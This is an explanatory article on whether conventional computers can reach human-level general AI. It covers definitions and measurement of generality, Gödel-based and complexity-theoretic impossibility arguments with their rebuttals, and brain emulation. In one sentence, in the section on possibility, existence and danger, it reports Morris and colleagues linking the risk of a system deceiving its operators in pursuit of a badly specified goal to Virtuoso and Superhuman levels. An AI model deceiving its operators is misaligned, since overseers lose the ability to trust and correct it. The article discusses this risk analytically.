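# Human-level general AI: whether ordinary computers can reach it, and how generality is defined and measured

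## What human-level, general and conventional computing mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that performs as well as people, or better, across most cognitive tasks. Researchers have argued since the mid-twentieth century over whether an ordinary digital computer could run such a system. Several companies now say they aim to build AGI, and some people think it already exists. Much of the argument depends on what "general" and "human level" mean.

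Chess programs show that a system can be very good at one task without being general. According to the developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, and it searches more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Version 19 gains up to 44 more points on Elo, the standard chess rating scale. But Stockfish can only play chess, so it cannot write a letter or explain in words why it moved a bishop.

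A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions, reason and act. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimated chess ratings of 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro. The median grandmaster on the website Lichess is rated 2730 at fast chess. Under the usual Elo formula, the Gemini model, rated 529 points lower, would score a little under 5% of the points against such an opponent. But both models can also write programs, translate, answer questions about law, and give a readable account of a chess position.

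Stockfish is therefore narrow AI, because it performs well on one task and cannot apply the skill to others. The language models have much more generality, meaning breadth of tasks, but perform much worse at chess. Performance and generality can change independently. Bhaskar and colleagues joined a small language model to a chess network and raised its rating from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of training. The resulting model, QUEEN, beats far larger models at chess, but the higher rating did not widen the range of things it can do.

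### The Levels of AGI grid

The best-known attempt to classify AI by both performance and generality comes from Google DeepMind. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out a grid with two columns, narrow and general, and six rows for levels of performance.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
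| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; language models at short essays and simple coding | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none yet |
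| 5: Superhuman | better than all people | Stockfish; AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none yet (superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to people who already have the skill in question. For instance, a system's written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks and may be superhuman at a few. Learning new skills and recognising when to ask for help count towards the level, but physical work does not.

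Language models appear in two cells because their abilities were uneven, a profile usually called "jagged". Morris and colleagues judged them Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging overall, because they were still weak at mathematics and factual accuracy. The empty cells reflect a judgement about the systems of that time, and models have improved a great deal since.

The grid's main weakness is that it doesn't define generality exactly. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks that make a system general or fix the share of them that it must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people are also better at some tasks than others, and left the figure as an open research question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI by how well they could settle a dispute,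 gives the grid partial marks because of this imprecision. The step from human percentiles to levels needs more specification, and there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). However, several levels are harder to change unnoticed than a single threshold.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, raise a different objection. Generality comes in degrees, they argue, and anyone who wants to forecast a system's effects has to know how general it is. Above a null value for systems that can do nothing, they set five levels:

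- **G.1, single speciality.** The system masters one task and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related ones. AlphaGo belongs here.
- **G.2, task domain mastery.** It masters a family of similar tasks, as a Waymo driverless car does with driving and navigation.
- **G.3, multiple domains.** It works across domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet here.
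- **G.4, majority of domains.** It works across most human cognitive domains.
- **G.5, fully general.** It can do every human cognitive task.

This complaint is fair about the two columns but less fair about the definition behind them, because Morris and colleagues describe generality as a range of tasks, and a range can be wider or narrower. The five levels separate a driverless car from a Go program, which the grid would put in the same column. The higher levels are coarser. G.3 includes both ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could also operate a web browser. Much of the current argument about AGI concerns the step from G.3 to G.4, and settling it would require counting cognitive domains, for which there is no agreed list.

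### Where the term AGI came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which argued that this technology and molecular manufacturing could set off an arms race in which each side felt pressure to build up, and perhaps to strike, before the other. Gubrud used the term for systems, conscious or not, that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations.

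Few people noticed the term's first use, and it was later coined again. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin around 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought its provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, gives the year as 2001.) The older label "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy, where it concerned whether a program can really have a mind. Goertzel was never quite happy with "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

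Companies then adopted the term. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI by economically valuable work, and when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said the money would support building AGI. The term's meaning shifted as investment grew. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says many people now use "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or are asking about consciousness. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains.

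### Which people, which tasks, which tools

"Human level" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a set of chess tests for language models, rated the best model at about 758, on a different scale from the Lichess figures above. That was slightly above the average player and far below a master, so the model had reached human level at chess only if the 
comparison is with the average player.

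Definitions of AGI differ in which people they compare a system with. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a single "well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, and place the system at a percentile of that sample. The choice can change a system's rating. For example, a system could be better at contract law than most adults who finished upper secondary school but worse than nearly every lawyer. It would then rate high on Burnell and colleagues' scale and low on Morris and colleagues'.

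The meaning of "human-level" also depends on which tasks are included. A common definition, which goes back to Legg and Goertzel, describes AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This excludes physical tasks such as cooking and plumbing, but it doesn't specify how many cognitive tasks there are or how to weight them. Researchers who build tests from the psychology of human abilities are trying to supply a list of these tasks.

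Tools are easier to overlook, though people who test a model nearly always run it inside a harness, the software that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. Burnell and colleagues think it best to test the whole system, harness included, because that is what people actually use. But they concede that this makes the same model look more intelligent with a better harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz no longer measures a model's memory if the model can search the internet. At a minimum, they say, the people in the human baseline, the sample whose scores serve as the comparison, should get the same tools as the machine. This rule is sensible because a language model with access to the chess engine Stockfish would beat every grandmaster, as would a ten-year-old with the same access.

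### The AI effect

People may abandon even a standard that specifies the people, tasks and tools involved once a machine meets it. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics attributed the win to brute force, and chess lost much of its standing as a sign of intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler's line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" is the best-known description of this shift, which observers call the AI effect.

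Béchard (2025), in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, reports that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam and that GPT-4.5 passed the imitation game in 2025. The imitation game is Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation, yet the GPT-4.5 result barely made the news. Béchard cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who thinks people downgrade such tasks to mere mechanical abilities so that they can keep something distinctive for humanity.

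Vanity is probably part of why the field kept redrawing the line between machine and human, but dropping chess as a test of general intelligence also corrected a mistaken belief. Before Deep Blue, a reasonable person could believe that a machine would need broadly useful abilities to beat Kasparov, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. The complaint about shifting standards is more convincing when someone sets a broad test in advance, a system passes it, and people then stop accepting the test without giving a reason. Musser observes that the leading AI companies, having made AGI their goal, have now been trying to erase the line instead.

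### Conventional computing

Conventional computing means running programs on ordinary digital processors, including graphics chips, rather than on quantum or biological hardware. Its theory dates from 1936, before such processors existed, when Turing described an imaginary device that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an unlimited tape. Machines with different tables do different jobs. Turing proved that one of these machines, the universal machine, can do the job of any other. Its tape holds a coded copy of the other machine's table along with that machine's input, and the universal machine looks up each rule in the copy and carries it out.

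A stored-program computer holds both instructions and data in memory as numbers. The processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves to the next. Loading different numbers changes the task without changing the circuits, so the same laptop can run Stockfish and a word processor. Engineers first got an electronic computer of this kind working in 1948.

Universality has limits. Real memory is finite, imitating another machine can be very slow, and Turing proved in the same paper that no program exists for some well-defined problems. The theorem supports the claim that if any program can think, an ordinary computer with enough memory and time can run it, but it doesn't show that such a program is possible.

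A floating-point number is a fixed number of digits plus an exponent that places the point, like 6.02 × 10²³ but in binary. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers. Researchers measure how much computation a program takes in FLOP, and how fast a machine is in FLOP per second.

A neural network is an ordinary program that consists mostly of these operations. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a number, the weight, then adds up the products and a constant and passes the total through a simple function. One common version replaces negative totals with zero:

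*y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*)

With inputs of 0.5 and 2, weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and a constant of −0.1, the output is 0.4, which takes two multiplications and two additions to compute. A language model with four billion weights needs roughly eight billion such operations to produce each word or piece of a word.

Programmers write the code that does this arithmetic, but they do not choose the weights. Training does that. The weights start out random. The training program compares the network's output with the desired output, which for a language model is the next piece of some real text, and expresses the error as a single number *L*. It works out how *L* would change if each weight changed slightly, then shifts every weight a little way in the direction that reduces the error:

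*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small step size. After many repetitions the weights produce useful output, often in ways that nobody planned or can easily work out from the numbers. Graphics chips speed this up by doing thousands of operations at once, though any stored-program computer could do the same calculations more slowly.

A program can learn its weights and still be narrow. Deep Blue scored chess positions with a handwritten formula. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to score them by playing against itself. Stockfish's developers eventually replaced their own handwritten formula with a neural network, which made the program stronger but no more general.

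### Possible, existing, dangerous

Arguments about AGI often confuse three questions that need different evidence. Whether AGI is possible on conventional hardware depends on what programs can compute and on what human thinking consists of, so a low test score today cannot show that it is impossible.

Whether AGI exists yet depends on how it is defined and measured. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that it had arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Morris and colleagues replied that AGI requires reliability as well as breadth. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. This standard covers how a system acquires its abilities as well as what it can do.

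Whether AGI would be dangerous depends on its autonomy and tendencies as well as its ability. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an agent that acts by itself, and point out that people may choose to give a very capable system little autonomy. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. Narrow systems can also do harm. Morris and colleagues expect the risks from these systems, and from general ones below the Expert level, to come mostly from what people do with them. They associate the risk that a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal mainly with the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels.

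## Two arguments that no ordinary computer could reach human level

An ordinary computer with enough memory and time can run any program, so a proof that no such computer could reach human level has to show either that no program is good enough or that nobody could find one that is. Lucas used a theorem of mathematical logic in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) to argue that no program is good enough, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argued that even if a suitable program exists, finding it by training on human behaviour would take impossibly long.

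### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system consists of definite axioms, which are its starting assumptions, and definite rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if its rules never lead to both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about whole numbers.

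Gödel gave every formula and every proof its own whole number. The claim "this is a proof of that formula" then becomes a claim about two numbers, which a calculation can check. With this code he built an arithmetical sentence, *G*, that amounts to "the system contains no proof of *G*". If the system proved *G*, it could also confirm by calculation that a proof exists, and so would also prove the denial of *G*. A consistent system therefore has no proof of *G*. That is what *G* states, so *G* is true.

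Lucas applied this to machines. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a limited number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. Anyone with enough patience could write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules, and a run of the machine would then read as a proof. The argument continues as follows:

1. Suppose that the arithmetical statements a mathematician can establish are exactly those that some formal system *F* can prove.
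2. Construct *G*, the Gödel sentence of *F*.
3. *F* is consistent, so it has no proof of *G*.
4. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning and sees that *G* is true.
5. The mathematician has now established something that *F* cannot prove, which contradicts step 1.

Since *F* could be any system, Lucas concluded that no machine is a complete model of the mind. Turing's theorem about the limits of programs is easier to prove and applies directly to machines. But Lucas (2003), looking back at the debate in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, explained that Gödel's theorem also brings in the question of truth.

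Adding *G* to the axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence. So does a system with a rule for adding such sentences forever. Lucas compared the situation to whole numbers: for each one there is a greater, although none is greater than all of them. Douglas Hofstadter objected in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a person would eventually lose track too. To carry on after an infinite series of additions, a person needs increasingly complicated ways of naming the stage reached, and no fixed rule supplies all the names.

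### The assumption of consistency

Most critics deny that the mathematician is entitled to rely on step 3. Turing had already answered a version of the argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He accepted that every particular machine has limits of this kind, but pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that a person who outdoes one machine hasn't outdone all machines at once. Lucas replied that the dispute is about whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He argued that if a mind is a machine, some single machine must be able to do everything that mind can do, so even one trivial failure rules out a candidate machine.

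That reply answers the point about beating one machine at a time, but human error is a bigger problem for Lucas. The philosopher Hilary Putnam observed that Gödel's reasoning shows the mathematician only that if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true. *F* can prove this too. To outdo *F*, the mathematician must also know that *F* is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Nobody knows how to check the consistency of a system complicated enough to match everything a mathematician can do, and logicians have been wrong about far simpler systems. Early set theory looked obviously sound until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it.

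Lucas saw the difficulty and gave several answers. The standard rules of logic allow any statement to be proved from a contradiction, yet people are not willing to say just anything. When they notice a contradiction in what they have said, they withdraw one of the two claims. Lucas therefore regarded their inconsistencies as mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine, rather than part of how they normally operate. He also argued that a mind may give informal reasons for trusting its own consistency, and that it has to assume it is consistent in order to think at all.

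These answers describe people fairly well, but they could also describe a program. A program can contain a contradiction without printing every possible sentence, and it can withdraw a claim when it finds a conflict. Lucas considered a machine with a rule for suppressing contradictions and rejected it as arbitrary and irrational. Even if he was right, it would still be a machine. Turing had said in a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, and that the theorems place no limit on the intelligence of one that makes mistakes.

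Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes by their own standards, so he considered only what the mathematical community would accept, after reflection, as beyond doubt. He argued that a program producing those beliefs would have to be either unsound or too obscure for anyone to recognise as sound. He found both options implausible. Natural selection, he argued, could hardly have produced a special program for advanced mathematics, because skill at it gave our ancestors no advantage.

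However, natural selection could have favoured a general learning ability that people later applied to mathematics. Something comparable has happened in machines. Training produces networks whose weights nobody can read as a list of axioms, and AI systems proved several famous open theorems in 2026. An obscure and fallible program that does good mathematics is therefore no longer implausible.

Penrose also tried to make the argument work without checking *F* from outside. Suppose a mathematician is certain that their own considered beliefs are true, and then learns "I am *F*". They can then be certain that *F* is sound, and that *F* with "I am *F*" added as an axiom is sound too. So they accept the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system, which the system cannot prove, although it was supposed to capture everything they could conclude. David Chalmers replied in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*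 (1995) that being certain of one's own soundness leads to a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a machine, so that certainty is the assumption to reject.

C. H. Whiteley's reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and made a simpler point. Consider the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, so it is true, and everyone else can see that. People, like machines, can therefore be unable to assert a sentence about themselves that outsiders can see is true.

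Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that a system cannot match people on every problem if it is both accurate, meaning that it never makes a false claim, and trusted, meaning that people assume it is accurate. People can use this assumption to solve a problem about the system that the system cannot solve itself. Without the assumption, they lose their advantage. Lucas's mathematician likewise beats the machine only by knowing in advance that it is consistent.

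A weaker conclusion, which Paul Benacerraf drew in 1967, still stands. If a person is a machine of this kind, that person cannot prove which one. This doesn't prevent engineers from building AGI by training, because they can run a system without first proving that it is sound or equivalent to anyone's mind.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the argument, if successful, would refute the view that a machine could in principle have the same cognitive abilities as people. That would not rule out AGI under most definitions, which require human level on most cognitive tasks, not all of them. Lucas himself allowed that engineers might simulate any chosen piece of mental behaviour, and outdo people at much of it, so long as no one machine simulated every piece. He even accepted that a sufficiently complex device might answer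 the Gödel question correctly, but wrote that its makers would then have created a mind, and it would no longer count as a machine. Calling it a mind would not change whether it could do a job such as practising law.

### Quantum effects in neurons

If Penrose is right that no program can reproduce mathematical insight, then something in the brain must do what no program can simulate. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose allows that thinking may be some kind of computation, but not one that a Turing machine could carry out. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't provide such a process. Quantum computers can be much faster on some problems, but a conventional computer can calculate the same results given enough time and memory.

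Penrose therefore proposed new physics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, and a measurement yields just one of them. He suggested that gravity makes superpositions collapse without any measurement, after a time of roughly

*τ* ≈ *ħ* / *E*

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *E* is the gravitational energy of the difference between the superposed states. He further supposed that no program can compute the outcome. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff he located the process in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that stiffen cells and carry material inside them. The proteins would enter superpositions of different shapes and collapse together about 40 times a second, or once every 25 milliseconds. Each collapse would be a moment of conscious experience.

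The main physical objection concerns decoherence, the rapid loss of a superposition's quantum character as particles around it interact with it. A brain is warm, wet and crowded with moving charges. In *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and one in a microtubule about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes linked to thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the microtubule superposition would last only about a ten-billionth as long as the fastest of them.

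Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong superposition. His calculation used states 24 nanometres apart, but the Penrose–Hameroff model requires a separation about the size of an atomic nucleus. With this and other corrections, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They added that ordered water and surrounding gel might shield the microtubules and extend this to 10 to 100 milliseconds.

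Their correction about the separation is reasonable, since a test of a model should use that model's own distances. But the corrected figure is still at least 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond cycle, and the rest of their case depends on shielding they inferred but did not measure. Even if superpositions in neurons lasted long enough, Penrose would still need evidence that gravity causes collapse, that no program can compute the outcome, and that neurons use that outcome in reasoning. The only reason to expect that no program can compute the outcome is the argument from Gödel's theorem, so Penrose cannot use the physics to defend that argument.

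### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), often cited as another proof that computers cannot think, concerns what a program understands, not how well it performs. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the person understands no Chinese, and that a computer running the same rules wouldn't understand it either. Critics reply that the whole system of person, rulebook and room might understand Chinese. Whoever is right, the argument assumes that the answers match a native speaker's, so it gives no reason to expect a program to do worse than a person on any test of performance.

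### Learning human behaviour from data

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is a form of computation, so their argument doesn't depend on any special physics. They question whether engineers could find the right program. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless data and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

The data come from a distribution *D*, meaning a source of random examples in which some are likelier than others. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of appropriate ones in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the description of a situation. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit *K*, for which

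Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The left side is the probability that *A* responds appropriately to a random situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a blind guess would do so. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are appropriate, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and *A* must beat that by a margin *ε*(*n*). The margin may be small and may shrink as situations grow longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia doesn't need to succeed every time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than that. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They set the standard very low so that a proof that the problem is hard would apply even more strongly to real engineers.

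Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the input's length, *n*, such as *n*². A problem is intractable if every method eventually needs far more steps than that as the input gets longer. For an input of length 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

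Researchers usually show that a problem is intractable by reduction. They take a problem already known to be hard and show that a fast method for the new problem would also solve the old one quickly. Since no fast method exists for the old problem, none exists for the new one.

Van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives a size limit *k* and random pairs (*x*, *y*), in which *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. It must decide whether some efficient program within the size limit always predicts *y* from *x*, or whether no program within the limit does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

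These possibilities can be hard to tell apart, as a cipher shows. Suppose *y* is one bit of an encrypted version of *x*. A short program containing the secret key predicts *y* perfectly, but the examples look like coin tosses to someone without the key. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, on the standard but unproved assumption that the hardest problems in a large class called NP have no fast solution, even using randomness.

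The reduction treats *x* as the situation and *y* as the behaviour:

1. Suppose a fast learning method *M* solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give *M* the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and let it produce a program.
3. Repeat this several times, test each program on new examples, and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

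This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and with high probability. Hirahara's result rules that out, so *M* cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this conclusion the Ingenia Theorem.

They conclude from it that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but differs from people in exponentially many situations. They apply the same conclusion to separate abilities such as language and perception, and argue that nobody could quickly assemble a mind from parts, since that would be a fast solution to the whole problem. A press release reprinted in ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible* went further, with "ever" in its headline. The paper itself describes human-level AI as possible in principle but infeasible in practice.

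### Which distribution the proof is about

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that a reduction of this form can work but denies that it concerns human behaviour. In the informal description of AI-by-Learning, *D* contains pairs of situations and human responses, but the proof requires *M* to learn from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the cipher above. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still be unable to break ciphers, so its failure on cipher data would not contradict its success on human behaviour. The proof shows only that no fast method learns every such distribution, and computer scientists have known something close to this since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work.

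To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the task of sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can learn this task from a few examples with a little arithmetic. Yet every step of the proof still applies, because the proof uses no fact about people. If it showed that learning human behaviour is intractable, it would also show that learning to sort images by brightness is intractable.

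The mistake is to treat the hardness of a whole class of problems as the hardness of one member. Guerzhoy compares it to satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition on a list holds. Take three conditions:

- *x* or *y* is true.
- *x* is false or *z* is true.
- *x* is false or *z* is false.

If *x* were true, the second condition would make *z* true and the third would make it false. So *x* is false, and the first condition makes *y* true. When every condition mentions only two variables, ruling out one option forces the other, and a computer can follow these chains quickly even with a million variables. With three variables in a condition, ruling out one option still leaves two, and the combinations can multiply until no known method can search them in a practical amount of time. Satisfiability in general is intractable on the usual assumptions,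 but the list above is easy, so one has to examine a particular list to tell whether it is hard.

Van Rooij has previously studied a similar contrast in human thought. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), which she wrote with Patricia Rich and others, examines how people cope with a complex world even though choosing a rational action is intractable in some cases. People may manage this because the situations they face have structure that makes them easier than the worst case. Learning from what people do could be easier than the worst case for the same reason.

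The Ingenia paper limits *D* to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, and van Rooij has defended this limit as significant. Guerzhoy replies that it excludes far too little. Human conversation has grammar, human chess moves obey the rules of chess, and natural images contain edges and objects, but the limit requires none of this structure. Giving Ingenia perfect data and a low standard also does not make the result a lower bound on the real difficulty, although van Rooij and colleagues claim it does. They asked her to learn from any distribution in a huge class, which may be much harder than learning from people.

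Guerzhoy sees three obstacles to repairing the proof. One is that the paper doesn't define "human-like" precisely. A mathematical proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical description of that behaviour, and nobody has one.

The proof has another problem if it relies on a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms, so perhaps some of their responses are as unpredictable as cipher output. But working memory is small, and people usually do long calculations on paper. Learning is easier if the training data include the written steps. If the data omit them, the task may be hard for an uninteresting reason, as when a learner has to predict messages encrypted with a secret key. Many of the algorithms people carry out also exist as computer code, which a learner could study.

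The remaining obstacle concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. No learner is best on all possible data, but one whose bias suits the data can learn quickly. Convolutional networks look for the same small patterns all over an image, which helped them learn image recognition from photographs. Guerzhoy acknowledges that the existing proof covers every learner, so bias creates no error in it. Bias becomes a problem once *D* is restricted to human behaviour, because a repaired proof would have to show that no bias, known or unknown, suits such data. Theorists are still working out why learning succeeds as well as it does. *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, presents a mathematical model of trained networks as only "a first step".

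Guerzhoy's objection removes a proof of impossibility, but he does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. That question remains open, and evidence about actual learners will have to settle it.

Some of that evidence is already available. A language model chooses each piece of text from tens of thousands of possibilities, and it matches what a person wrote far more often than a random guess would. Yet van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing systems miss even their low standard of doing slightly better than chance. Defenders of the theorem can answer that it describes how difficulty grows as situations become longer, so success at any particular length doesn't contradict it. That is correct, but it also weakens the forecast about the next few decades, because the theorem doesn't give a length at which learning should start to fail, and models already handle situations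 many pages long.

The theorem is also about learning to imitate human behaviour, whereas human level is usually judged by performance. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and became stronger than any person. Even if the proof were repaired, it would not rule out exceeding people in this way, at least on tasks where a program can check its own results.

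### Since the objection

Van Rooij has continued to defend the theorem. In the preprint of *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest wrote that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning, and that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human thought and behaviour reliably. The journal version (2026) keeps the remark about the sun but changes the other phrase to "cannot realistically" and limits the claim to behaviour across many domains. The preprint also flatly denied that machine learning will yield workable accounts of general human abilities, while the journal version states that there is no good reason to expect them. The revised claims are more careful, but both versions treat the theorem as established, and neither discusses Guerzhoy's objection, which appeared in 2026 in the same journal as the theorem.

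Guerzhoy has added an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or the assumption behind the theorem is false and the supposedly hard problems have fast solutions. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the assumption, although most computer scientists believe it. His earlier paper suggests a less drastic possibility, that producing human-level minds may not be one of the hard cases. The argument works best against the broad claim, which van Rooij and colleagues also make, that nobody can automate the creation of minds. It is weaker against their theorem, because evolution had billions of years and did not learn by copying examples of human behaviour.

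## Copying the brain: emulation and estimates of its computing power

Everyone agrees that the human brain has human-level intelligence, and many researchers treat its existence as evidence that a computer could have it too. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain produces human thought and behaviour.
2. The brain is a physical system.
3. A digital computer with enough memory and time can simulate the relevant physical processes closely enough to have the same abilities.
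4. Therefore some program has human-level ability.

People who think that thought depends partly on a non-physical mind reject the first premise. Penrose rejects the third, because he thinks neurons use physics that no program can reproduce. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumes that powerful enough computers could do what the brain does. Carlsmith calls this view widely shared and lists Lucas, Penrose, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel among the sceptics. Dreyfus argued that human skill depends on a body and on know-how that nobody can write down as rules. That is a problem for programmers who write rules by hand, but someone simulating neurons wouldn't have to state the rules.

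A digital computer rounds every number, while voltages in the brain vary continuously. This is another worry about the third premise, but probably a minor one, because the brain is noisy and very fine differences in voltage are unlikely to matter. Carlsmith cites estimates that a neuron's voltage carries 6 to 7 bits, or roughly 64 to 128 distinguishable levels, and that a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, stores at least 4.7 bits. He guesses that 8-bit numbers, which have 256 levels, would be precise enough. The simulation only has to match the original brain's abilities, so it doesn't matter that it would soon drift away from what that brain would have done.

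The argument is a good reason to believe that a suitable program exists. It doesn't tell anyone how to find it.

### From tissue to simulation

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to get the program for human-level AI by copying it from a brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a roadmap for doing this, following a 2007 workshop in Oxford. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since then and keeps the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail.

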